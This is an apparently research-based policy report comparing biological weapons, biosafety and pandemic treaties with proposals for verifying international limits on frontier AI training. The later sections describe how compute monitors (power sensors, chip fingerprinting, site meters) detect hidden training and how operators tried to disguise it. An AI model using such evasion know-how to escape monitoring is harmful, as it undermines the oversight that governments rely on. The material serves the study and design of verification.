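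The comparison is only weak evidence in favour of small forums. Nearly 100 governments wanted binding rules in Geneva, but the United States was among the opponents, and it would have the same objections in a meeting with China alone. A smaller forum removes the vetoes of Russia, Israel and everyone else, which would help if the United States and China wanted an agreement that others were blocking. There is no sign yet that they want one on autonomous weapons. The bilateral talks also produced quick results largely because the presidents did not have to agree on definitions, monitoring or even a joint text.

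Today's refusals may not be permanent. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention and endorsed two declarations on military AI before its government changed, and the government could change again. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A treaty would still need a willing president and the Senate's consent.

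For now, the evidence favours the sceptics on binding limits. It modestly supports the advocates of small forums on incidents, where both powers can gain without giving anything up. The incident-reporting channel will be a better test than further summit statements. To make it work, Washington and Beijing would have to require their companies to report incidents, agree on a reporting threshold and share information they would rather keep secret. If they cannot do that, they are unlikely to agree on inspections of each other's data centres.

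## What states have agreed on biotechnology so far

States have accepted binding limits on biotechnology of a kind they have so far refused for AI. Almost every government has promised never to make biological weapons, but the ban has no inspectors. About 170 have joined a treaty on moving genetically modified organisms across borders, though several leading exporters of modified crops stayed out. A newer agreement on pandemics cannot take effect until governments agree on one annex.

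### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. According to NTI's *The Next 50 Years* (2025), it was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban the production of an entire category of weapons. It now binds 189 states (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). Israel and Egypt are among the few states outside it, and both are also outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel never signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and Egypt signed but did not ratify it.

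The convention bans any microbe or toxin, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because it has no list of forbidden microbes, it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972, but this wording also makes cheating hard to identify. A laboratory that tests anthrax vaccines needs live anthrax bacteria, and the tanks that grow microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. A shell full of sarin is plainly a weapon, but an inspector who finds anthrax in a freezer still has to work out what it is for. Destroying a stockpile also achieves less than it does with chemical weapons, since a government that keeps a single vial can soon grow more.

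The main powers accepted the ban without inspections partly because they saw little military use for the weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed.

Members can still raise suspicions in several ways, but all are weak. They agreed in the 1980s to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many don't submit them. The convention's support office has about four staff, compared with about 500 at the OPCW. A member can also complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that the United States ran military biological programmes in Ukraine, but only China voted with it for an inquiry.

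The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of biological weapons, under rules that have not changed since 1990. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states called for a review of those rules in October 2026. Health agencies such as the WHO could help explain a suspicious outbreak, but UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) says that they only supply expert information and do not determine whether a state has broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

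### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of three states whose ratification it needed. Around the time it took effect, the Soviet government was greatly expanding its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its height.

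In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a weapons accident but could not inspect the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Russia then let British and American teams visit some of the civilian sites, but they never entered the military laboratories.

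The Soviet biological weapons program is the strongest evidence that a promise without inspections is not enough. Inspectors might not have caught it, though. Biopreparat could explain most of its equipment by pointing to its civilian work, and Syria later hid chemical weapons sites from the OPCW for a decade. But inspectors with a right to enter Sverdlovsk in 1979 might at least have disproved the Soviet claim that contaminated meat caused the anthrax outbreak there.

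Richard Guthrie has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit. The weapons' drawbacks are probably part of the reason too, since most armies have little use for a weapon that takes days to work and can infect their own side. Those drawbacks would matter less to a group that wanted to cause as many deaths as possible, and the convention binds only states.

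### How the verification protocol collapsed

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The draft would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and some production plants. A new organisation would have visited declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, because a weapons laboratory could pass for a legitimate one. It also feared that inspectors would learn secrets about its biological defences and that companies would lose confidential information. An inspector could, for example, carry away an invisibly small sample of a microbe strain that a drug company had spent years developing. American officials also thought that the draft's promises of scientific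 cooperation would weaken export controls. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and that year's review conference broke up without agreement.

The draft's supporters, including the European Union, expected regular visits to make cheating harder and to give members a routine way of settling doubts, though they did not claim that the draft could prove compliance. Their case was reasonable, but the draft would have subjected the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry and biodefence programme, to the most intrusion in return for modest assurance about others. American drug companies also distrusted the protocol, although American chemical manufacturers had campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

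The protocol faced other obstacles besides US opposition. China, Iran and Pakistan wanted it to loosen other countries' export controls. Some member states might also have refused to ratify the final text, but they never had to decide because the United States publicly rejected the protocol.

Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent them. Inspectors checking whether the laboratory served a peaceful purpose would have found that it did, so the proposed verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would probably not have stopped him.

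### The talks due to end in December 2026

The collapse discouraged members from discussing verification for about two decades. They returned to it at their 2022 review conference, although accusations of weapons research kept them from agreeing on a review of the convention's articles, according to GCSP's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The conference set up a working group, which decides by consensus, to recommend improvements in seven areas, including verification, national laws and scientific cooperation.

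Governments have moved slowly. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group's December 2025 session ended without the final report it was meant to adopt. At the ninth session, in August 2026, delegations began by reopening passages that their colleagues had accepted in informal talks. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told them he was "really disappointed" and adjourned the meeting early.

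Smaller groups made more progress later that week. By the end of August, negotiators had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). A deal may be further off than that figure suggests, because part of the agreed text had cleared only informal talks and none of it counts unless members accept the whole report. The remaining passages also include several of the hardest subjects, such as what should require consensus and whether new verification measures could be legally binding.

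Iran and Russia have raised most of the objections in recent sessions, but in August the American delegation also questioned references to legally binding measures and opposed letting donors other than member states finance a fund for scientific cooperation. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. In September 2025 President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention using AI. American diplomats have not yet explained how that could work without legally binding measures.

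The longest-running dispute is over transfers of materials and technology. One article of the convention forbids members to help anyone make biological weapons, while another obliges them to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes as fully as possible. If a state refuses to export a fermenter, it can cite the first article, and the would-be buyer can cite the second. Some importing countries class such refusals with sanctions as "unilateral coercive measures" and want a right to challenge them. Exporting countries insist that each government must decide for itself what is safe to sell.

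Many exporting countries coordinate their export decisions through the Australia Group, an informal group of 42 members that keeps a common list of sensitive microbes, toxins and genetic material. Members see the list as a way of carrying out the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries outside the group may see it as a cartel that decides which of them can have a biotechnology industry. Exporters have a strong case for refusing to sell to a suspected weapons programme, but the importers' complaint is fair when a refusal comes without an explanation or a way to appeal.

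The dispute affects everything else because negotiators have linked the subjects. The working group's main products would be one body to advise members on new science and another to arrange cooperation and assistance. In August delegates rearranged paragraphs to make the plans for the two bodies match, so agreement on one depends on agreement on the other. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that transfer controls remained deeply contested at the end of the session, though members settled one paragraph by recalling statements from earlier conferences.

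The group's tenth session is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Those are the last five days of its mandate. The following week, the convention's members are due to choose dates at their annual meeting for the 2027 review conference, which would decide what to do with the group's report.

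Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding." Guthrie reports that some delegates have privately begun to discuss using another treaty. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no article on sharing technology. Using the protocol would avoid the dispute over technology transfer but remove poorer countries' main reason to bargain.

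Even a successful session would not create an inspectorate. The draft would set up another working group to continue discussing verification. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, notes that investigators now have tools that earlier negotiators lacked, including better ways to trace a microbe's origin. Members may still disagree about whether to use them. The review conference after the 2027 one is not due until 2032, so anything members postpone next year could wait another five years.

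### The Cartagena Protocol and the missing exporters

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety covers living genetically modified organisms. Governments adopted it in January 2000, and it entered into force in September 2003. It supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity, and only parties to that convention may join. The United States cannot join because it signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it.

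The table lists the countries that grew the most modified crops in 2019, using figures from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes the crops.

| Country | Million hectares, 2019 | Status under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 71.5 | Cannot join unless it ratifies the parent convention |
| Brazil | 52.8 | Party |
| Argentina | 24.0 | Signed, not ratified |
| Canada | 12.5 | Signed, not ratified |
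| India | 11.9 | Party |
| Paraguay | 4.1 | Party |

The three countries in the table that are outside the protocol had about 57 percent of the world's area of modified crops. Australia and Chile, which export farm products but grow fewer modified crops, are also outside it. All five belonged to a group of six exporters that resisted a stricter text in the negotiations, and the sixth, Uruguay, later joined the protocol. Brazil's membership shows that a major exporter can accept the protocol.

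The strictest rules apply to organisms that someone will release into the environment, such as seeds. Before the first shipment, the importing country must be notified and give its consent. It has 270 days to decide and may refuse as a precaution when the science is uncertain. Grain for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade, faces much lighter rules. A country that approves a modified crop for these uses posts the decision in a shared database, and shipping papers must include a notice that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms. The exporting countries won this exception in the negotiations, but most of them did not join the agreement.

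Countries that stayed out of the protocol still faced import rules, because a Canadian company selling to a party must obey that country's law. The protocol also lets parties trade with non-parties, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricts such trade. China, a party, buys huge quantities of modified soybeans from both Brazil, which is also a party, and the United States, which is not. The protocol probably made the most difference in poorer countries, where a UN programme helped more than a hundred governments draft biosafety rules. The EU, by contrast, had its own approval system a decade before the protocol existed.

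The Cartagena Protocol, though widely supported, carried no legal weight in a WTO dispute with the main exporters that had not joined it. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the EU was delaying approvals of genetically modified crops. The EU cited the protocol in its defence. In 2006 the WTO panel declined to take it into account because some WTO members, including the three complainants, were not bound by it, and ruled that the EU had delayed too long.

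The absence of exporting countries would matter more in a treaty on synthetic DNA than it does in the Cartagena Protocol, because a country can stop modified seeds at its own border but cannot reliably stop an outbreak that begins abroad. The protocol does little to regulate synthetic DNA, since it covers living organisms, including viruses, but not DNA on its own.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

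The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 states supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. Parties would promise to improve disease surveillance and laboratory safety, and to share medical products more fairly in a pandemic.

Governments left the hardest part, how to share pathogens and the benefits that come from them, for an annex. Countries were already disputing this in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu to the WHO's laboratories because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines it did not expect to be able to afford. The annex is meant to give countries a reason to share. They would quickly hand over dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20 percent of the vaccines,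 tests and treatments they were producing, at least half of it as a donation.

Negotiators disagree about how to link access to pathogens with the sharing of benefits. Richer countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that nobody could then tell which company had used a sequence and owed something in return. The African states have proposed that countries or regions keep control of the material and data. A manufacturer would have to sign an access agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

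Companies may be able to obtain sequences elsewhere, which weakens the developing countries' position. Pakistan answers that finding a sequence somewhere is different from lawful, traceable access under agreed rules, and that countries will share quickly only "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Requiring users to identify themselves could also help biosecurity by recording who had obtained dangerous sequences. But it might slow legitimate scientists in the first days of an outbreak, when speed matters most.

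In September 2026, WHO member states were still discussing even the meaning of "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. The negotiators' ninth meeting ended on 13 November without a final text. They plan further rounds in January, February and March, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*.

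The target is now the Assembly's meeting in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). A WHO statement from May 2026, reproduced in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), had raised the possibility of a special session that year, but the schedule of further negotiating rounds makes that unlikely.

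States cannot sign the agreement until they have settled the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. If those came as slowly as the first 60 or so for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the agreement would enter into force around 2031. The WHO's tobacco treaty needed 40 ratifications and got them in less than two years.

The United States is not taking part. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the country to leave the WHO and stop taking part in these negotiations. The withdrawal from the WHO took effect a year later. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the 2025 Assembly that the agreement would preserve the failings of the WHO's response to Covid-19. Many of the companies that would make the vaccines developing countries are negotiating over are American. They could still choose to sign contracts with the WHO, but the US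 government would have no duty under the agreement to encourage them.

### Whether states must already control synthetic DNA

Berman argues that the Biological Weapons Convention already obliges governments to act on DNA synthesis. Its ban covers microbes and toxins whatever their origin or method of production, which includes synthetic ones, as review conferences have confirmed. Article IV requires each member to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory. What is necessary changes with technology, so measures that were adequate 50 years ago may not be now. In her view, Article IV now requires national rules that make synthesis providers screen their orders, and a state without such rules may be in breach.

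Her second source of law is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. It binds every UN member, including Israel and Egypt. States must outlaw such weapons for private groups and control the production, use, storage and transfer of related materials. Berman reads the resolution as covering synthetic agents too. She finds further support in the International Health Regulations, which require states to maintain the capacity to prevent outbreaks, and in the Pandemic Agreement's articles on prevention.

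She concedes that none of these texts mentions synthetic biology and that most countries have not acted. A 2021 survey she cites found no biosecurity framework in more than 100 of 195 countries. This is a problem for her argument, because under the law of treaties the parties' later practice can count as evidence of what they meant. If Article IV plainly required screening, nearly every member would be in breach, yet governments have not been accusing one another of it.

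The texts also give states more room than she allows. Article IV lets each member decide which measures are necessary. A government could argue that it does enough by punishing anyone who makes a biological weapon and licensing work with dangerous microbes. Most DNA orders are for harmless fragments, which are not biological agents. Resolution 1540 defines related materials partly by reference to existing treaties and control lists, so it may not cover a newly designed dangerous sequence that is on no list.

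Berman quotes a passage from the working group's draft report to support her view, but it can also be read as evidence against it. The passage recommends that members develop guidelines and regulations on the misuse of synthetic biology and AI, "filling a gap not currently covered by any other international processes". Diplomats who believed that the convention already required such rules would have less reason to describe a gap. This reading is uncertain because the passage refers to "processes", and a legal duty can exist before anyone has set up talks on how to fulfil it.

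Her broad point is more convincing than the specific one. A government that knew a local company was sending whole smallpox genomes to anonymous customers, and did nothing, would struggle to defend itself under Article IV. But the article can hardly be read as setting how short a fragment a provider must check, or what proof of identity it should ask for. The Australia Group's list is closer to a working rule. It covers genetic material from listed microbes, including synthetic copies, so a provider that needs a licence to export them has to know what it is shipping. However, the list does not apply to sales within a country.

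No court or inspectorate is likely to settle whether Article IV requires control of DNA synthesis. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 mainly collects national reports and arranges help. The 2027 review conference could declare that Article IV does require it, and no state would have to ratify anything. Consensus would be difficult, because members struggle to agree even on less demanding text. Without consensus, a health ministry could still use Berman's reading to justify a domestic screening law.

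### Which obstacles a screening agreement would meet

Equipment with both peaceful and hostile uses was the biggest problem for the 2001 protocol, because inspectors would have had to judge how a laboratory intended to use it. Screening synthesis orders partly avoids this problem, because a provider can check an order without judging a government's intentions. But screening would not catch a state that uses its own synthesis machines for a weapons programme, so it cannot replace inspections of states.

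Richer countries can meet demands for technology transfer more easily with screening software than with fermenters, because they can give the software away and train people to use it without adding to anyone's ability to make a weapon. Bernauer and colleagues found that assistance attracts members, which suggests that sharing software would help recruitment. But governments that want vaccines or production equipment may regard software as a poor substitute, and the pandemic talks give them reason to hold out for more.

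Commercial secrecy remains a serious problem because the sequences a company orders can reveal what drug it is developing. Customers would therefore resist a system that showed their orders to foreign officials. An agreement could leave the orders with the provider and require only a check that its screening works, for example through test orders. This would be far less intrusive than letting inspectors take samples in a drug factory.

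Mistrust is the hardest obstacle to work around in designing an agreement. American officials remember that Soviet scientists hid a weapons programme behind civilian research, while Russia accuses the United States of doing the same in Ukraine. Developing countries expect to hand over samples and receive little in return. A contract can address their complaint by guaranteeing money and supply, but a screening agreement would not tell the United States or Russia anything new about what the other is doing in secret. It could still succeed if both countries treat it as protection against private attackers, whom they have equal reason to fear, and keep it out of any forum where every member can block it over the older dispute.

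## Whether compliance could be checked: draft agreements and technical trials

Unlike a screening agreement, an agreement to limit frontier AI could not succeed unless rival governments learned something about each other's secret work. Each side would be giving up an advantage and would want evidence that the other had done the same. Researchers have drafted rules for gathering that evidence, and in 2026 several of them tested instruments that might supply it.

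### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, but their draft has enough numbers and deadlines to show what checking compliance would involve.

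Each party would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so the limit is well below what the most advanced current models use. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller runs would be allowed without it.

Each party would first have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. It would keep a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update this at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Before a training run that needed approval, it would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computation.

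The United States and China would have the most access. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present at each of these runs and approve it in writing, so either country could stop one. Inspectors and instruments would also monitor the declared clusters, and any cluster they could not monitor adequately would have to stay switched off. A technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. The draft does not guarantee other members the same access.

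A party that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The suspect would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The accuser could then ask the agreement's Executive Council for a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access to the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a breach, it could impose extra monitoring, demand that the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", such as cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware. The other parties would agree beforehand not to retaliate against a proportionate strike.

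This procedure would be weakest in a dispute between the two main parties. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, no single state can block a challenge inspection. Under the draft, an American government that suspected China would have to act alone, and it could hardly bomb Chinese data centres without risking a nuclear war. Resuming its own training would be a more believable penalty. Monitoring would then matter mainly as a way to give each government early warning that the other had broken the deal.

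### How the agreement would end

Scher and colleagues want the limits to last until the dangers have passed. They suggest signs such as a record of several years of solving the problem of controlling AI systems, and a consensus among experts that the methods work. Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None specifies when its purpose is fulfilled. They mostly set out what happens if a state wants to leave before then. The omission matters little for a ban on biological weapons, which few governments expect to lift, but governments would want to know how long they were giving up the economic benefits of better AI.

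Finke proposes an agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Governments could therefore sign before the hardest scientific question was settled. But a government that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposal until the five years ran out.

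A member could also leave early, in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke based that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because members with a longer notice period might still be bound when an outsider was ready to train. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010.

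Scher and colleagues ask for twelve months, and would require the departing state to remove or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. They worry more about a member leaving to race than about an outsider catching up. A great power that had decided to race seems unlikely to give up its chips, and they acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the consequences. The right period depends partly on monitoring. Finke notes that the four-month figure assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If members could track nearly all the world's chips, they would have more warning and could accept a longer period.

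### Finding the chips

Governments could probably track new AI chips from the factory, because so few factories make them. Taiwan, where most leading chips are made, could not sign an agreement as a state, but Scher and colleagues point out that it already admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips that have already been sold are harder to track. No government has a complete register of them, and smugglers may have taken the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s into China alone.

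The table shows which clusters Scher and colleagues think a government could find. It also shows how long each cluster would take to reach the draft's limit and a hypothetical limit a hundred times higher. The times assume that the chips run at half their top speed, as Scher and colleagues assume for a cluster of 16.

| Hidden H100s | Could other governments find them? | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
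|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very difficult | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |

A hidden cluster of a thousand chips could exceed the draft's limit in under two weeks, and nobody knows whether a foreign government would find it. The same cluster would need more than three years to exceed the higher limit, so a government in a hurry would have to use a site large enough for others to notice. A higher limit is therefore much easier to check, but it would also allow more capable models.

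After a chip is registered, inspectors still have to confirm that it is where its owner says it is. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes measuring tiny manufacturing differences in each chip before it is sold. A trusted server would later send the chip a challenge, check its identity from the reply and estimate its distance from the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply reveals much less about the chip's location, since many things can cause a delay.

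*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a small trial of the timing idea, which used response times to rule out false locations for a rented chip but could only narrow the true location to a region. Of the 169 reference points that responded, one had a wrong recorded location, which the method detected and discarded. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists a simpler check, in which officials would ask owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, but classes it as novel. The paper suggests using American export controls to test such methods before they are needed for an international agreement.

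These tools would not cover all the hardware that can train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. It also assesses only the technical feasibility of each method, so a good rating does not mean that a government would allow it.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspectors' visits to data centres as "currently deployable", though it warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and others, who judge that the most demanding audits, designed to catch an operator who is actively deceiving the auditor, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes remote video tours, in which an auditor directs the camera, as relatively established.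 Visits and videos can confirm that the declared chips are present, but an auditor would struggle to tell by looking whether they are training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

Measuring a chip's electricity use is one way to tell whether it is training an AI model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They also tried four ways of disguising training, and an improved version of the software caught at least 99 percent of attempts for three of them.

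Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The monitor recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU doing the work its operator had declared, then raised an alarm whenever the current differed from that recording. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of testing, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if an operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training with no sign of failure. Inspectors would therefore have to control how the recording is made.

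Kimpson's test ran a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, on a single chip, so the results may not carry over to a large data centre. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these by looking for alarms from many chips at the same time, since a large training run uses thousands at once, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

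A meter on the main power supply would avoid the need for a sensor on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use has a faint rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the readings from such a meter. When the operator hid nothing, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective of the eight kinds of concealment they tried hid up to 73 percent of five-minute samples, but the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs over a full day.

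In small experiments, concealment also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent. A cheat would then need more time or more chips, and either would give inspectors a better chance of noticing. These figures are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data centre, not measurements of a real one. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

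All these trials try to distinguish training from ordinary use, a distinction that may become less helpful. Developers increasingly refine their models after the main training, partly by having a model generate answers and learn from them. A monitor would also have to recognise this mixture of generation and training.

Chips could also transmit data about their use or run only with permission. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which readings from the chips' sensors identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest disguised cases. The operator controls those chips, so inspectors would need hardware that resists tampering. Scher and colleagues repeat a 2024 estimate that robust versions would take two to five years to develop and say they know of no significant progress since. Chips that a foreign government could switch off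 exist only as a design, and armies would probably be the last to accept them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all data that enters and leaves an AI cluster. Investigators could later compare this record with what the operator declared. The method would provide only raw evidence, so they would still have to establish whether the work was legal.

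Intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared sites. They already use satellites, intercepted communications and informants, but they keep their success rates secret, so outsiders cannot judge how many hidden data centres they would find. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and forbidding parties to interfere with one another's satellites. An insider might reveal more about a secret project than any instrument could, as Pasechnik did about the Soviet biological weapons programme, but he defected only after the programme had run for many years.

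### The objection that software leaves nothing to inspect

Sceptics argue that these methods check the wrong thing. Dasdan lists "verification impossibility" among the reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An inspector can weigh uranium or count shells, but a model is a file that anyone can copy, and a better training method may exist only in one researcher's head.

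Better methods would also weaken any limit on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in two years two chips could do what takes 16 today, and the threshold for monitoring would have to fall accordingly. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation to about a seventh.

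The usual reply is that inspectors can monitor chips instead of software, because training a frontier model takes a large cluster, however good the idea behind it. This answer is good for large training runs today but poor for existing models, since a few chips can run a copy. Scher and colleagues themselves say that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work.

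They would therefore also restrict research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice if a group disappeared into a secret project. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that inspectors could examine training data for forbidden improvements, such as too much text written by other AI systems, but that the limits would probably be difficult to define.

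None of these checks on research has had a public trial. They might expose a programme with hundreds of staff, but Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. Interviewing thousands of scientists about their thoughts would be far more intrusive than metering a building. Nobody could verify a ban on ideas, as the sceptics say, but they are wrong to conclude from this that nobody could verify any limit on AI. A promise not to carry out very large training runs at known sites concerns machines that inspectors can visit and measure.

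### Laboratories and DNA orders

Governments have some experience with biological inspections, even though the 2001 protocol failed. While negotiating it in the 1990s, Britain and several others held practice inspections at laboratories and drug plants. Britain concluded that inspectors could gather useful information while companies protected their secrets. However, the hosts were volunteers with no weapons programmes to hide, so the exercises tested whether hosts could tolerate a visit but not whether it would expose such a programme.

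Regulators can test synthesis screening much more directly, by placing an order and seeing whether the provider stops it. Berman describes two such tests by outsiders. In 2006, a *Guardian* journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA sent to a private address. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that they could easily order gene fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Reading a provider's written policy would not have revealed these failures.

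A regulator could use the same approach to measure how well a country's providers comply. If it placed 59 randomly chosen test orders and providers stopped them all, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of similar orders would get through. To be equally confident that fewer than 1 percent would get through, it would need 299 orders without a failure. The tests would have to be secret, authorised and harmless, and providers would have to learn the results so that they could correct their mistakes.

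Even a perfect score would apply only to the kinds of orders tested. Berman reports that AI tools can now help design harmful sequences that are not on any list providers check. Researchers are developing software that also screens for dangerous functions, but the methods are still changing. Stricter settings also flag more harmless orders, so a regulator would have to measure how often providers delay legitimate research. Benchtop machines would need separate checks.

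### Which promises could be checked soon

Chemical inspectors look for a substance, which a laboratory can identify in a sample. They need to find a large quantity of it to detect a military programme. AI inspectors would look for an activity, since the same chip can switch between permitted and forbidden work. Biological inspectors often have to judge intent, because the same microbes may be used for a vaccine or a weapon.

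| Promise | What inspectors would check | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy a declared chemical stockpile | Shells and tanks | Done, under OPCW supervision |
| Screen DNA orders | Providers' responses to test orders | Could begin now |
| Declare large AI data centres | Buildings, chips and power supply | Could begin now, with visits |
| Carry out no large training runs at declared sites | Power use and records of work | Tested on single chips and in simulation |
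| Keep no hidden cluster of about 1,000 AI chips | Sales records, intelligence and informants | Nobody has shown that this would work |
| Make no secret biological weapons | Laboratories and their purposes | Inspections could raise or settle doubts, but not prove compliance |
| Do no forbidden AI research | Staff, documents and training methods | Only proposals |

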